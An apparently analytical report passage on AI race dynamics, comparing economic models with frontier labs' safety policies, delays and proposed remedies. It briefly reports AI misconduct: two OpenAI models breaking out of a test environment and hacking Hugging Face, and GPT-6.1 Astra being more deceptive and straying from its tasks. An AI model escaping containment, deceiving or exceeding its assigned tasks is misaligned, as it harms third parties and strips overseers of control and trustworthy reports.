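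Players may have chosen unsafe development more than half the time because a small lead was worth a great deal. Being unsafe in every round carries a risk of a setback of up to 90%, but against a rival who is always safe, one unsafe choice in a nine-round race is enough to win the whole prize. Even in the most dangerous version, that one choice brings only a 10% risk. A player who makes it can expect about 99 units, compared with 59 for being safe throughout. The rival then has a reason to be unsafe twice, and so on.

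The rival's behaviour best predicted what a player did next. A player who otherwise had a 50% chance of acting unsafely had about a 70% chance if the rival had just done so. Players could have copied their rivals out of fear of losing, a wish to punish them, or both. Copying also means that restraint can spread, as it does in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker. In the most detailed analysis, when both players had just been safe, being one full step behind raised a 50% chance of unsafe development to about 57%. This effect was barely significant (p = 0.048), and a very similar analysis found a smaller effect that was not significant. When a player had just been unsafe, the pattern tended to reverse, and players who were ahead were more likely to be unsafe again. Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their planned tests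 had failed, so the patterns need to be confirmed in a new experiment.

The rules also encourage players who are behind to take risks. Only the winner can suffer a setback, so a player who expects to lose has nothing to fear from unsafe development and might catch up through it. Armstrong and colleagues' model makes the same assumption, which has the same effect on weak teams, but Polborn's doesn't.

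### AI models in the same game

In August 2026, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had AI models play the game. Each of seven models played 30 two-player races against itself. These are the average rates of unsafe development over the first five rounds for people and for six of the models:

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
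| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% |

Models with similar averages could be following different rules. Claude Opus 5 was almost always unsafe when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%. GPT-5-nano was mostly safe at every risk level. The three Gemini models became safer as the risk rose. People barely responded to the risk, but they differed from one another much more than copies of any one model did. When Pham and colleagues sorted the races into eleven common patterns of play, people showed all eleven and Claude Opus 5 showed only two.

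Two of the models also played races with three, four and five players. GPT-5-nano was unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84%, 87% and 84%. Neither became steadily less safe as rivals were added, but the payoffs also changed with the number of players, so these races do not isolate the effect of extra competitors.

Instructions affected the models' choices far more than competition did. Telling a model that it was running a company with a high appetite for risk, rather than a low one, raised its rate of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. Among human players, results on a gambling test taken before the race barely predicted how they played.

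It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this thoroughly only on Qwen2.5-7B, an older and much smaller model, which recalled the rules 97% of the time but calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. That is little evidence of how well Claude Opus 5 understood the game. The experiment is more useful as a warning against using AI players as stand-ins for people or companies, since a researcher could have found a careful industry or a reckless one by choosing a different model.

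### How similar are AI labs?

Hill and Stein give three conditions for their results to carry over to another field. Competitors have to agree in advance on which projects are valuable, losing has to carry a significant penalty, and quality has to come more from steady work than from lucky breakthroughs. Frontier labs seem to meet the first condition, since all are trying to build more capable general-purpose models. Whether they meet the second depends on how much a lab loses by finishing second, which nobody has measured for AI as Hill and Stein did for proteins.

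The third condition fits some kinds of safety work better than others. Testing a model before release takes time, and a lab with an extra month can run more tests. Controlling systems much more capable than today's may require a new idea, which an extra month might not produce. So racing is more likely to reduce testing than to be the reason a hard research problem remains unsolved.

Protein scientists rushed even though anyone could look up the quality of their work. AI labs may be even more tempted to rush their precautions against a rare catastrophe, because outsiders can hardly judge those precautions. But a lab's leaders would suffer from a catastrophe, while a scientist who publishes a poor protein structure loses very little.

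Other teams could also repair a bad structure for about $120,000. The first team's haste wasted money and time, but anyone could still try again. If the worst AI failures are irreversible, the same haste would do far more harm, and labs that understood this might be more careful than the scientists were. Tan's argument is a reason to doubt this, because a lab that expects its rivals to go ahead anyway may ignore a danger it can't prevent.

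The games resemble AI development less closely than the past research races do. Participants played against strangers for about twenty minutes, for a few pounds. They couldn't talk, sign an agreement or hire an inspector. A handful of labs whose leaders know each other are more like Van Huyck's repeated pairs than his groups of fifteen, which improves their chances of reaching the better equilibrium if they are in an assurance game. But labs, unlike the participants, have investors to satisfy and staff who might leave for a faster rival.

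In Domingos and Han's game, a setback hurts only the player who took the risk, so the game tests the race without the commons problem. People still chose unsafe development more than half the time. A version in which one player's setback also wiped out the rival's earnings, or took money from a bystander, would show whether people become more careful when others share the danger or less careful because they bear only part of it.

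## Which model best fits what AI labs have done about safety?

Since 2025, labs have rewritten their safety policies, held back AI systems and asked for rules. The three models make different predictions about when labs will do these things, so we can compare those predictions with what the labs did. This is weaker evidence than an experiment, because nobody can vary the prize or the number of rivals for frontier labs, as economists do with volunteers.

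### What each model predicts

Suppose (with invented numbers) that a lab has finished a new model and could delay its release for another month of safety work. The extra work would lower the lab's own expected losses from an accident but postpone $60 million of sales. The lab might lose customers to rivals that release in the meantime, or miss a chance to win customers from rivals that wait. Amounts in the table are in millions of dollars.

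| | Own losses avoided by waiting | Sales postponed | Customers at stake if rivals wait | Customers at stake if rivals release | What the lab does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commons problem | 50 | 60 | 0 | 0 | Releases either way |
| Patent race | 100 | 60 | 80 | 80 | Releases either way |
| Assurance game | 100 | 60 | 20 | 80 | Waits only if rivals wait |

In the commons problem, the lab releases its model because it bears so little of the harm. If courts doubled its share, it would avoid $100 million of losses by waiting, and it would wait whatever its rivals did.

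In the patent race, the lab doesn't wait because it could lose customers worth $80 million. It would wait if its lead were big enough to cut that potential loss to $30 million. Closer rivals, more rivals or a larger prize would make waiting more expensive.

In the assurance game, a lab that releases alone gains only $20 million, perhaps because its rivals would notice and respond quickly. The lab therefore waits if it is confident its rivals will wait too.

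Higher liability would also slow the lab in the patent race, because waiting would cost it $140 million but avoid $200 million in losses. So a lab that responds to liability isn't necessarily in a commons problem. It would be better evidence of a commons problem if a lab took too little care even when no rival was close.

Calls for common rules are also a poor test of which model fits, because labs can gain from such rules in both a commons problem and a patent race. Only labs in deadlock would not gain from them. The kind of rule labs call for is a better test, because labs in an assurance game need only proof that the others are waiting, while labs in a prisoner's dilemma also need penalties.

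### OpenAI's clause about careless rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lets the company lower its required safeguards if another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities but without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the clause included Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extinction risks.

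A lab has no reason to write such a clause in the simple commons model, but it does in the patent race, where a careless rival can take customers from a careful lab. OpenAI gives a different reason. It says a rival's release raises the danger for everyone and limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards can achieve.

That argument is stronger for misuse than for loss of control. If OpenAI's model refuses to help somebody build a weapon, that person can turn to a rival's model, so the refusal may prevent very little. But each system that could escape human control adds a separate danger. In the earlier example of forty releases, each with an independent 1% chance of disaster, the last release still adds about 0.7 percentage points to the total risk, compared with 1 point if it were the only release.

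The requirement to stay more protective than the rival also limits how far standards could fall. If two labs both had this clause, neither could let its standards fall below the other's, so a race to the bottom would need at least one lab without such a limit. A lab that cared only about winning would have no reason to limit itself like this, though it might want to appear to have done so.

The clause lets OpenAI do less about safety when a rival is careless, but it doesn't require OpenAI to do more when a rival is careful, which is what one would expect a lab in an assurance game to do. OpenAI may also never act on the permission the clause gives it.

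### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

In 2023, Anthropic promised not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, no longer includes that promise. The company attributed the change to a "collective action problem". It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful would set the pace and the world might be less safe. According to Futurism, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

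Anthropic acknowledged in the policy that this situation had not yet arisen. It was preparing for the possibility of careless rivals, much as the protein scientists Hill and Stein studied hurried because they might have a competitor.

Anthropic's old promise also let it lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach a dangerous capability without equivalent protection, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. They see the main change as a different default. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could relax them if its rivals were careless, but it now starts from weaker ones and promises more in three situations.

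| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Match or exceed their safety, and delay until it can |
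| Strong evidence that a competitor has a better safeguard, at a cost Anthropic could match | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The threshold for "highly capable" is high. For now, it means a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one.

The promise to delay while ahead closely matches Armstrong and colleagues' race model, in which the leader can be only as careful as its lead allows. The promise to match careful competitors fits an assurance game, but it depends on strong evidence about all of them, so one secretive lab is enough to cancel it. If four rivals each had an independent 80% chance of providing such evidence, all four would provide it only 41% of the time.

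Neither promise to delay applies when several labs are equally advanced and at least one of them can't show that it is safe. Race models predict the least safety in that situation. Anthropic would still have some commitments there, such as keeping its existing protections against misuse for chemical and biological weapons, but it hasn't promised to delay.

A lab could write this policy even if it didn't want the prize. Suppose, in the table of predictions, that no customers are at stake and that waiting prevents no accidents if rivals release anyway. The lab would wait if its rivals did, because waiting would cost $60 million and avoid $100 million of losses, and it would release if they didn't. A lab that thought itself the most careful might even expect its own pause to make a catastrophe more likely, which is the reasoning behind Tan's saviour premium. So the policy is good evidence that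 Anthropic takes its rivals into account, but weaker evidence of why.

Anthropic kept the protections it already had, which cost money, but dropped its promise to wait, which could have made it lose its position. That fits a race, where losing time hurts a lab more than anything else. Under the commons model, we would expect cuts to both. But Anthropic also dropped its commitment to reach, regardless of what other labs do, a much higher level of security against theft by foreign governments. Williams and Freund note that this now appears only among its recommendations for the whole industry. Much of the benefit of that security would go to outsiders, so this part of the change also fits the commons model.

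Williams and Freund had always thought it unlikely that Anthropic would actually pause. If they are right, the new policy changed Anthropic's promises more than its behavior. They also point out that the old rules gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a dangerous level, because doing so would have triggered expensive safeguards or a pause.

### Offers to slow down together

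In June 2026, the Anthropic Institute, Anthropic's research arm on AI's effects on society, offered a slowdown if other labs verifiably joined it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude, its AI model, now wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its systems, and warned that AI might become able to build its own successors. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* quotes the company as wanting the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Anthropic added that a meaningful slowdown would need several well-resourced labs in several countries.

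A lab in an assurance game would say this, but a promise costs little if its condition is unlikely to be met. If a slowdown would cost Anthropic $10 billion and the company saw a 2% chance of a worldwide agreement, the offer's expected cost would be $200 million. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation of almost $1 trillion. An analyst interviewed by SiliconANGLE (2026) called the announcement strategic marketing and doubted that anyone could check compliance, since a training run is easier to hide than a missile silo.

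The AI researcher Jeremy Howard argued that Anthropic didn't need to wait for anybody. In a post that Willison (2026) reproduces, he proposed that the lab with the best model stop using it to develop frontier AI while giving everyone else access to it. He thought the frontier would then stand still by definition, though another lab could use the model to build a better one. His plan resembles Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, in which the leader slows down and lets the follower catch up. Howard doesn't want AI to slow down, however. He objected that Anthropic was asking for restraint while using its best model to move faster.

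The "Pacing the Frontier" letter followed on 28 July. More than 1,200 employees of leading labs signed it, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing automated AI development. Axios reports that the signatories said "intense competitive pressure" prevented any lab from slowing down alone, and that OpenAI had helped to shape the letter's wording.

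The letter didn't ask any company to slow down at the time. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) that many signatories wanted the option of a pause rather than a pause itself. Signing therefore didn't reduce a lab's sales or slow its work, so employees could have signed in any of the three games. The letter is evidence against deadlock if the signatories spoke for their companies, but an employee may fear a catastrophe more than the company's investors do.

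In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for compulsory outside testing and a government power to block dangerous releases, but said that tougher measures could wait. His September essay went further and called for labs to pace frontier development. In October, a draft law that Anthropic had shared with congressional offices leaked. Anthropic's head of federal affairs explained that the ideas in the September essay were so new that the company was still working out whether and how to turn them into law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, took the draft as a sign of how little the company would settle for. A lab that badly wanted a common rule would presumably ask Congress for one, though a few weeks is not long to write it.

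### Models that labs held back

Delays are better evidence than statements because a lab gives something up when it delays. Anthropic withheld its Mythos model for four months for safety reasons, according to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI paused part of its frontier development after two of its models broke out of a test environment in July and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

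None of this fits a race in which labs will accept any risk to stay ahead. In February, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind suggested that no company could slow down without help from regulators, according to Semafor. Nine months later, Anthropic held back its new models without a common rule in place.

But a lab can withhold a model from customers and still use it. In March 2026, before Anthropic had told the public about Mythos, it asked 130 of its research staff how much the model helped them. The median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would have without AI, although Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. So the company gave up sales while it held Mythos back, but its researchers still benefited from using it. To slow a race to build better models, labs would have to pause training or internal use, not just general release.

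A lab also has selfish reasons to hold back a bad model. According to Reuters, the Wall Street Journal reported that GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its assigned tasks. Businesses would not want such a model to handle their records, and a break-in had just embarrassed OpenAI. The delay was also short, since OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Choi and colleagues' model predicts delays like this when a firm would lose more from an unsafe launch than it would gain by going first. Nothing in the reports suggests that OpenAI was waiting for a rival to hold back too.

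OpenAI's handling of its own danger threshold is harder to interpret. Its 2025 framework required it to halt development of a model with "critical" hacking ability until it had specified adequate safeguards. In August, OpenAI announced that its upcoming Astra model might have reached that level and that the company was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It released GPT-6 Astra within weeks. OpenAI had always planned to update the framework before reaching this level, and it changed several safety practices at the same time. But rewriting a rule just when it may require the company to stop gives outsiders little basis for trust.

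### What labs reveal about safety spending

The best test of the models would compare each lab's safety investment with its lead, its number of rivals and its liability, but labs disclose too little for outsiders to do this. Anthropic lists dangers, test results and safeguards among the contents of its regular risk reports, but not its safety budget, staff numbers or days of testing. The list of public disclosures in OpenAI's 2025 framework also omits all three. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could have promised a minimum level of staffing or investment for its safety goals.

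Evidence about testing time is limited. The Decoder mentions reports from 2025 that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4's release in 2023. A patent race model predicts this, because OpenAI had fewer close rivals in 2023. But OpenAI had also begun to release models more often and automate more of its tests, so each review could be shorter without reducing the total effort. Anthropic moved from testing after three months of improvements to testing after six, explaining that the shorter interval had led its teams to prioritize frequency. So neither the length nor the number of tests reliably measures care.

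Anthropic publishes some safety goals and its progress towards them. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that in October, almost three months ahead of schedule, the company finished building an automated method for finding ways around its protections against chemical and biological weapons. The method was meant to do at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders who look for such weaknesses for rewards. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies also added safeguards to new models when tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

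Labs have therefore been willing to pay for at least some precautions while competing closely. Both examples involve safeguards that a lab can add without delaying a model's release for long, so they don't show how much delay a lab would accept.

### Does being first win a lasting prize?

The patent race model fits only if the leader keeps the prize. So far, no lab has kept its lead for long. OpenAI launched ChatGPT well ahead of its competitors, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, later praised Google's comeback from being "way out of it", according to Frontier Voices' *Competition*. By June 2026, Howard was calling Anthropic the top lab. Within about three months, OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that the model was hailed as a "generational leap".

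Latecomers have also done well commercially. Anthropic had no revenue when ChatGPT appeared. *Two Anthropics* (Dubach, 2026) puts its revenue at about $100 million in 2023 and $1 billion in 2024, rising to a rate of about $10 billion a year by late 2025. Investors have discussed valuing Thinking Machines Lab, a much younger company, at $50 billion, which suggests they don't expect the current leader to take the whole market.

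Cheaper models are close behind the frontier. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has said Chinese labs are only months behind, though he thinks inventing something is about a hundred times harder than copying it. Many of those labs publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Jack Clark of Anthropic has observed that by late 2025 open models running on users' own machines could handle nearly 89% of common queries. A lab with a lead then earns extra money only on harder tasks, though those may be the tasks businesses pay most for.

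Distillation, or training a model on a rival's outputs, makes catching up cheaper. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale, The Next Web reported. One American official told Reuters that the US government saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. People familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

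Labs plainly don't hold back and let others pay for progress, although Doraszelski's model predicts that they would if copying were easy enough. One possible reason is that a lab has to work near the frontier to copy what it finds there. Another is that even a few months in the lead are worth a great deal, and a series of short leads can drive a race as well as one long one. Harris and Vickers found that firms compete hardest when they are close together, as are labs that keep overtaking one another.

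Fast growth also gives a lab a reason to hurry, even if it has no competitors. A business whose revenue grows tenfold in a year grows by about 21% a month. If a delay pushed all of that growth back by a month, revenue would be about 17% lower in every later month for as long as the growth lasted. This is an upper limit, because one late model wouldn't hold back the whole business.

The largest prize may still lie ahead. If AI takes over AI research, a lead of a few months could widen instead of shrinking, because the leader would use its better models to build the next ones. Past market shares are weak evidence about whether that will happen. Labs that believe in such a prize will race for it even if every earlier lead was temporary, just as the scientists Hill and Stein studied raced for rewards they overestimated.

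### Regulation, customers and sincere concern

Governments caused some of the labs' caution. Nolan reports that in the summer of 2026, the Trump administration's export controls forced Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks, and officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Counting these actions as voluntary would overstate the labs' restraint.

Laws may also explain why labs' safety policies look alike. Bengio and colleagues found that twelve companies published or updated one in 2025. Anthropic has described its policy as part of a "race to the top", in which rivals copy good practices, but Dubach points out that similar policies could reflect similar pressure from regulators. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document explaining how its practices meet California and European Union requirements. Williams and Freund note that lawmakers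 also built on the companies' policies when they wrote those rules.

Customers reward reliability, which is probably partly why OpenAI shelved a model that strayed from its tasks. But they can also object to safety limits. Early in 2026, the US Department of Defense wanted Anthropic to lift its bans on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, and the department declared it a supply-chain risk. OpenAI signed its own agreement with the department the same week. A judge temporarily blocked the government's action in March, but the episode still shows how quickly a customer can turn to a rival when a lab won't drop its limits. According to Frontier Voices, OpenAI got terms that the department had refused to offer Anthropic, so this wasn't simply a less careful lab undercutting a more careful one.

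Many people at the labs sincerely believe that AI is dangerous. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, and his colleague Jacob Coxon resigned in September over what he saw as a reckless race with OpenAI. Leaving a well-paid job is better evidence of belief than signing a letter. But believing that AI is dangerous doesn't necessarily lead people to slow down. Hubinger stayed and said that Anthropic was trying its best, although it had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe. Staff who fear AI may still develop it quickly if they think a rival lab would be worse.

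### Who gains from the rules that labs ask for?

Labs could also be asking for rules because the rules would protect them from competition. Large companies can afford compulsory audits more easily than small ones. If audits cost $50 million a year (an invented figure), they would take about 0.5% of Anthropic's revenue at its late-2025 pace of $10 billion a year, but half the revenue of a start-up earning $100 million. A limit on the speed of development would also tend to keep the leader in front and stop newcomers from catching up. Restrictions on open-weight models would remove the cheapest competition.

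Some details of the proposals count against this suspicion. Amodei would test only models that use more than a set amount of computing power, and Anthropic recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary paperwork. These exemptions help small firms that stay small, but a start-up that wants to challenge the leaders would still have to pass the tests. People from Meta also signed the July letter, and Meta would gain less than the leaders from a rule that kept every lab in its current position.

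Labs' responses to proposed laws may reveal more. Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman, accused technology companies of asking for one thing and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in states including Massachusetts. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged Anthropic's leaked draft not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law.

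Labs in deadlock would behave like this, praising restraint in general and resisting any rule that would bind them. But a lab can also want a national rule while opposing fifty different state rules, or support audits while disliking a particular bill. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Axios that the company was working on a formal policy for reporting serious AI incidents before any government had required one.

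As Bueno de Mesquita argued, a lab can sincerely want the rules it calls for and still have self-interested reasons for wanting them. The suspicion of self-interest is most serious when a proposal burdens rivals more than the lab that makes it.

### A verdict on each episode

| Episode | Patent race | Commons problem | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's clause on careless rivals, April 2025 | Good fit | Poor fit, unless rivals' models make its own safeguards useless | Partial fit, since it works only downwards |
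| Anthropic's dropped pledge, February 2026 | Good fit, especially the promise to delay only while ahead | Partial fit, for the weaker promise on security | Good fit on paper, but untested |
| Anthropic's conditional offer, June 2026 | Possible, because the offer cost little | Possible | Good fit if sincere |
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter, July 2026 | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Amodei's call for pacing, September 2026 | Possible | Possible | Possible |
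| OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Poor fit, though the delay was short | Good fit if OpenAI feared losses of its own | No sign that rivals' conduct mattered |
| Anthropic's pause in general releases, November 2026 | Poor fit, unless internal use continued at full speed | Possible | Poor fit if rivals kept releasing |

The letter and Amodei's essay don't show which model fits better, and the June offer does so only for someone who already trusts Anthropic. The two written policies are more useful. Both make safety depend on what rivals do, which a simple commons model can't explain, and Anthropic's also makes it depend on whether Anthropic has a lead.

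A patent race is therefore the best single description of how labs have changed their promises, but it doesn't explain why they have held back finished models. A lab would do that only if it expected an unsafe release to hurt it, whether through lost customers, a damaged reputation, legal trouble or its staff's guilty consciences. The commons model allows for these harms but predicts that they will be too small to make labs careful enough, because most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people.

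The assurance game has had no real test, since no lab has yet had proof that all its close rivals were holding back. Anthropic has promised in writing to match its rivals' restraint if it gets such proof.

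## What does each model recommend, and where do the recommendations conflict?

Governments and labs have to choose remedies before anyone knows for certain which model fits. If labs race for the prize, the remedy is to make winning less valuable or reduce the number of competitors. If they race because others bear most of the harm, the remedy is to make them pay for that harm or to limit their speed. If they race only because they distrust each other, proof of what their rivals are doing may be enough.

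### Sharing the prize

A windfall clause is a company's promise to give away a large share of any extremely large profits it makes from AI. O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the idea in 2020, mainly to spread the wealth. Bova and colleagues added it to Armstrong and colleagues' race model and found that it could also make labs more careful, because it narrows the gap between winning and losing.

The size of this effect depends on what the labs think of the donations. Let *τ* be the share of the prize that the winner gives away. Let *d* be 0 if a lab values a donated dollar as much as one it keeps, and 1 if it sees no value in donations at all. The clause multiplies each team's enmity by:

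(1 − *τ*) / (1 − *τd*)

In the earlier example, team A led team B by 0.2, their enmity was 0.5, and A chose a safety level of 0.4. If *d* is 0.3 and the winner gives away 68% of the prize, enmity falls to 0.2 and A can choose complete safety. A's expected payoff still doubles, from 0.4 to 0.8, because A no longer has a 60% chance of causing a disaster. B's rises from 0.2 to 0.64.

If the labs see no value in the donations, the clause doesn't change the risks they take, because it shrinks what a lab gets by winning and what it gets by losing in the same proportion. That is a serious weakness if a lab answers to shareholders. A tax on only the extra reward for leading would avoid this problem. In Gan's model, each lab keeps a basic value whoever leads. Cutting the prize to a third without changing that basic value lowers the labs' research from 50% of their computing power to 8% and the chance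 of catastrophe from 75% to 49%.

A lab so far ahead that it could be completely safe and still win would only lose money by signing a windfall clause. But labs could also sign before anyone knows who is ahead. In a typical two-firm case of this kind, Bova and colleagues find that both firms would pledge the whole prize as long as they thought giving it away was no more than about 40% as bad as a disaster. In a more dangerous race, they would accept donations they disliked even more. But the winner might refuse to pay, and having just built transformative AI, it might be powerful enough to obstruct the courts.

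### Having fewer labs

A merger can also make a race safer. Suppose a third team, C, has a capability of 0.3. If B joins A and the new company is as capable as A was, it leads C by 0.4, whereas A led B by 0.2. At the original enmity of 0.5, the new company can choose a safety level of 0.8 instead of 0.4.

OpenAI's charter contains a promise of this kind. If a safety-conscious project that shares its values comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, points out that the charter doesn't define such a project or say how close to AGI it must be.

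The next table shows how fewer labs and several other changes would affect the results in Gan's scenario. The numbers depend on the assumed 75% risk, so comparing rows is more useful than looking at any one number.

| Change | Computing power in research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None: three racing labs | 50% | 75% |
| Two racing labs | 11% | 53% |
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 81% |
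| Prize cut to a third | 8% | 49% |
| Every lab must put 25% into safety | 75% | 53.6% |
| One lab almost stops its research | 35% at each rival | 57% |
| Common rule on research | 0.06% | 6% |

With more labs, each lab takes into account a smaller share of the harm and has more rivals to take the prize from. A lab will wait another month only if doing so reduces the hazard by at least 5.0% when there are two labs, 8.3% when there are three, and 10.6% when there are four. These figures assume that splitting the industry into more labs does not itself add danger. If each additional lab brings its own danger, labs may respond by slowing down, but Gan finds that the total risk still rises in every case from one lab to five.

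Polborn's model leads to different advice. In it, the least careful firm endangers everyone whether or not it wins, and two is usually the most dangerous number of firms, so merging ten labs into two could be a mistake. A single lab would have nobody to race, but it would still ignore most of the harm to outsiders, and its customers would have no other supplier.

### Making labs pay for the risk

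In the earlier commons example with four labs, a catastrophe cost each lab $1 trillion and the public $96 trillion. Finishing a month early earned a lab $2 billion and added $100 billion of expected harm, but the lab counted only its own $1 billion share of that harm.

Liability would make a lab pay for harm after it happens, so it is more useful for accidents the lab survives than for catastrophes. If a catastrophe destroys the $1 trillion the lab was worth, the lab has nothing left to pay damages with, so the threat of a lawsuit adds little deterrence. Liability for smaller accidents can still reduce the risk of a catastrophe if the same carelessness causes both, and courts could strengthen this effect by awarding extra damages after near misses.

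A tax on risk avoids this problem because the lab pays in advance. In the example, any tax above $1 billion for each month saved would be enough to make the lab wait. A tax equal to all the harm the lab ignores would be $99 billion, which leaves room for error. If an assessor underestimated the added risk tenfold, the tax would still be $9.9 billion, enough to stop a lab with $10 billion to gain. But an assessor who overestimated the risk could hold back useful technology, and labs already don't collect all the benefits of their products.

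Compulsory insurance also charges the lab in advance, but an insurer can cover only what it could afford to pay. If a policy covered losses of up to $50 billion, the extra risk from finishing a month early would add about $50 million to the premium, which would do little to deter a lab with $2 billion to gain. The insurer's inspections might matter more than its prices, since they would give rivals some evidence of how careful the lab was.

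These charges also help in a patent race. They fall only on the lab that takes the risk, so they still affect its decision about whether to deploy first, unlike the shared catastrophe in Tan's model.

A government could instead require every lab to put more of its computing power into safety. Gan calculates the effect of raising the share from 5% to 25%. If the labs kept their research at 50%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 46%. But because the work would be safer, they would raise research to 75%, the most they can, and the chance would fall only to 53.6%. With a common rule on research as well, the chance would be 4.1%.

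*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) found that a large enough subsidy to one developer could make disaster as unlikely as desired. But subsidizing a developer only slightly more safety-conscious than its rivals often made disaster more likely by intensifying the competition.

### Commitments that depend on other labs

In an assurance game, labs need to know what the others are doing. Fudenberg and Koh give METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, as an example of an outside evaluator that could work inside a lab.

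Labs can also sign an agreement that takes effect only if everyone signs. Bova and colleagues design their windfall clause this way, and the same design would work for pacing. In the first two-lab example, labs in the prisoner's dilemma earned 3 each when both were fast and 5 each when both were careful. Signing is safe because neither lab is bound if the other refuses. After both sign, a lab could still earn 6 by cheating, so the agreement needs a penalty of more than 1. In the assurance game, a lab that cheated would earn 4 instead of 5, so the labs need proof of compliance but no penalty. In deadlock, neither lab would sign.

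Requiring everyone's signature gives each lab a veto. If five labs each have an independent 90% chance of signing, the chance that all five sign is only 59%. An agreement that needed only four signatures would be more likely to take effect, but a lab that didn't sign could then take customers from the four that did.

### Should labs know more about their rivals?

More information about rivals often raises the risk in Armstrong and colleagues' model, but helps firms keep pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's. The difference comes from what a lab can do with the information. Armstrong's teams choose their safety level once, so a leader that sees a close rival can respond only by cutting its own safety. Fudenberg and Koh's firms keep adjusting their speed, so each can punish the other for breaking an agreement.

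An evaluator could avoid much of this conflict by reporting whether a lab is keeping to an agreed limit, rather than how capable its best unreleased model is. Labs with roughly equal capabilities would then know whether to keep to the limit themselves, while a leader would learn little about how much safety it could cut. Detailed news about rivals is riskier without an agreed limit, because it gives labs a reason to hurry when there is no promise to enforce.

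Knowing each other's capabilities may also help labs reach an agreement. Bova and colleagues find that firms with this knowledge are often more willing to join a windfall clause, partly because they can choose a pledge just large enough to make the leader completely safe.

### Does limiting computing power help?

In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, a limit on computing power always delays AGI but makes it safer only if there are many firms. With few firms, the limit makes AGI more dangerous because it reduces safety work. In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

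A regulator would have to know which side of the model's dividing line the industry was on. The line falls where firms stop expecting to gain from AGI, so it depends partly on what labs privately believe. If the few labs at the frontier expect to profit from AGI, a limit on chips could delay AGI but make its arrival more dangerous.

Jensen and colleagues get a similarly mixed answer for a different reason. When developers are alike, a higher price for computing power makes them safer only if spending raises performance faster than it raises safety.

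Gan's common rule limits the computing power used for capability research, so it would not restrict safety work. It is harder to enforce than a limit on chips, because inspectors have to look inside the lab to learn what the chips are used for, rather than just count them.

### What can one lab achieve by slowing down?

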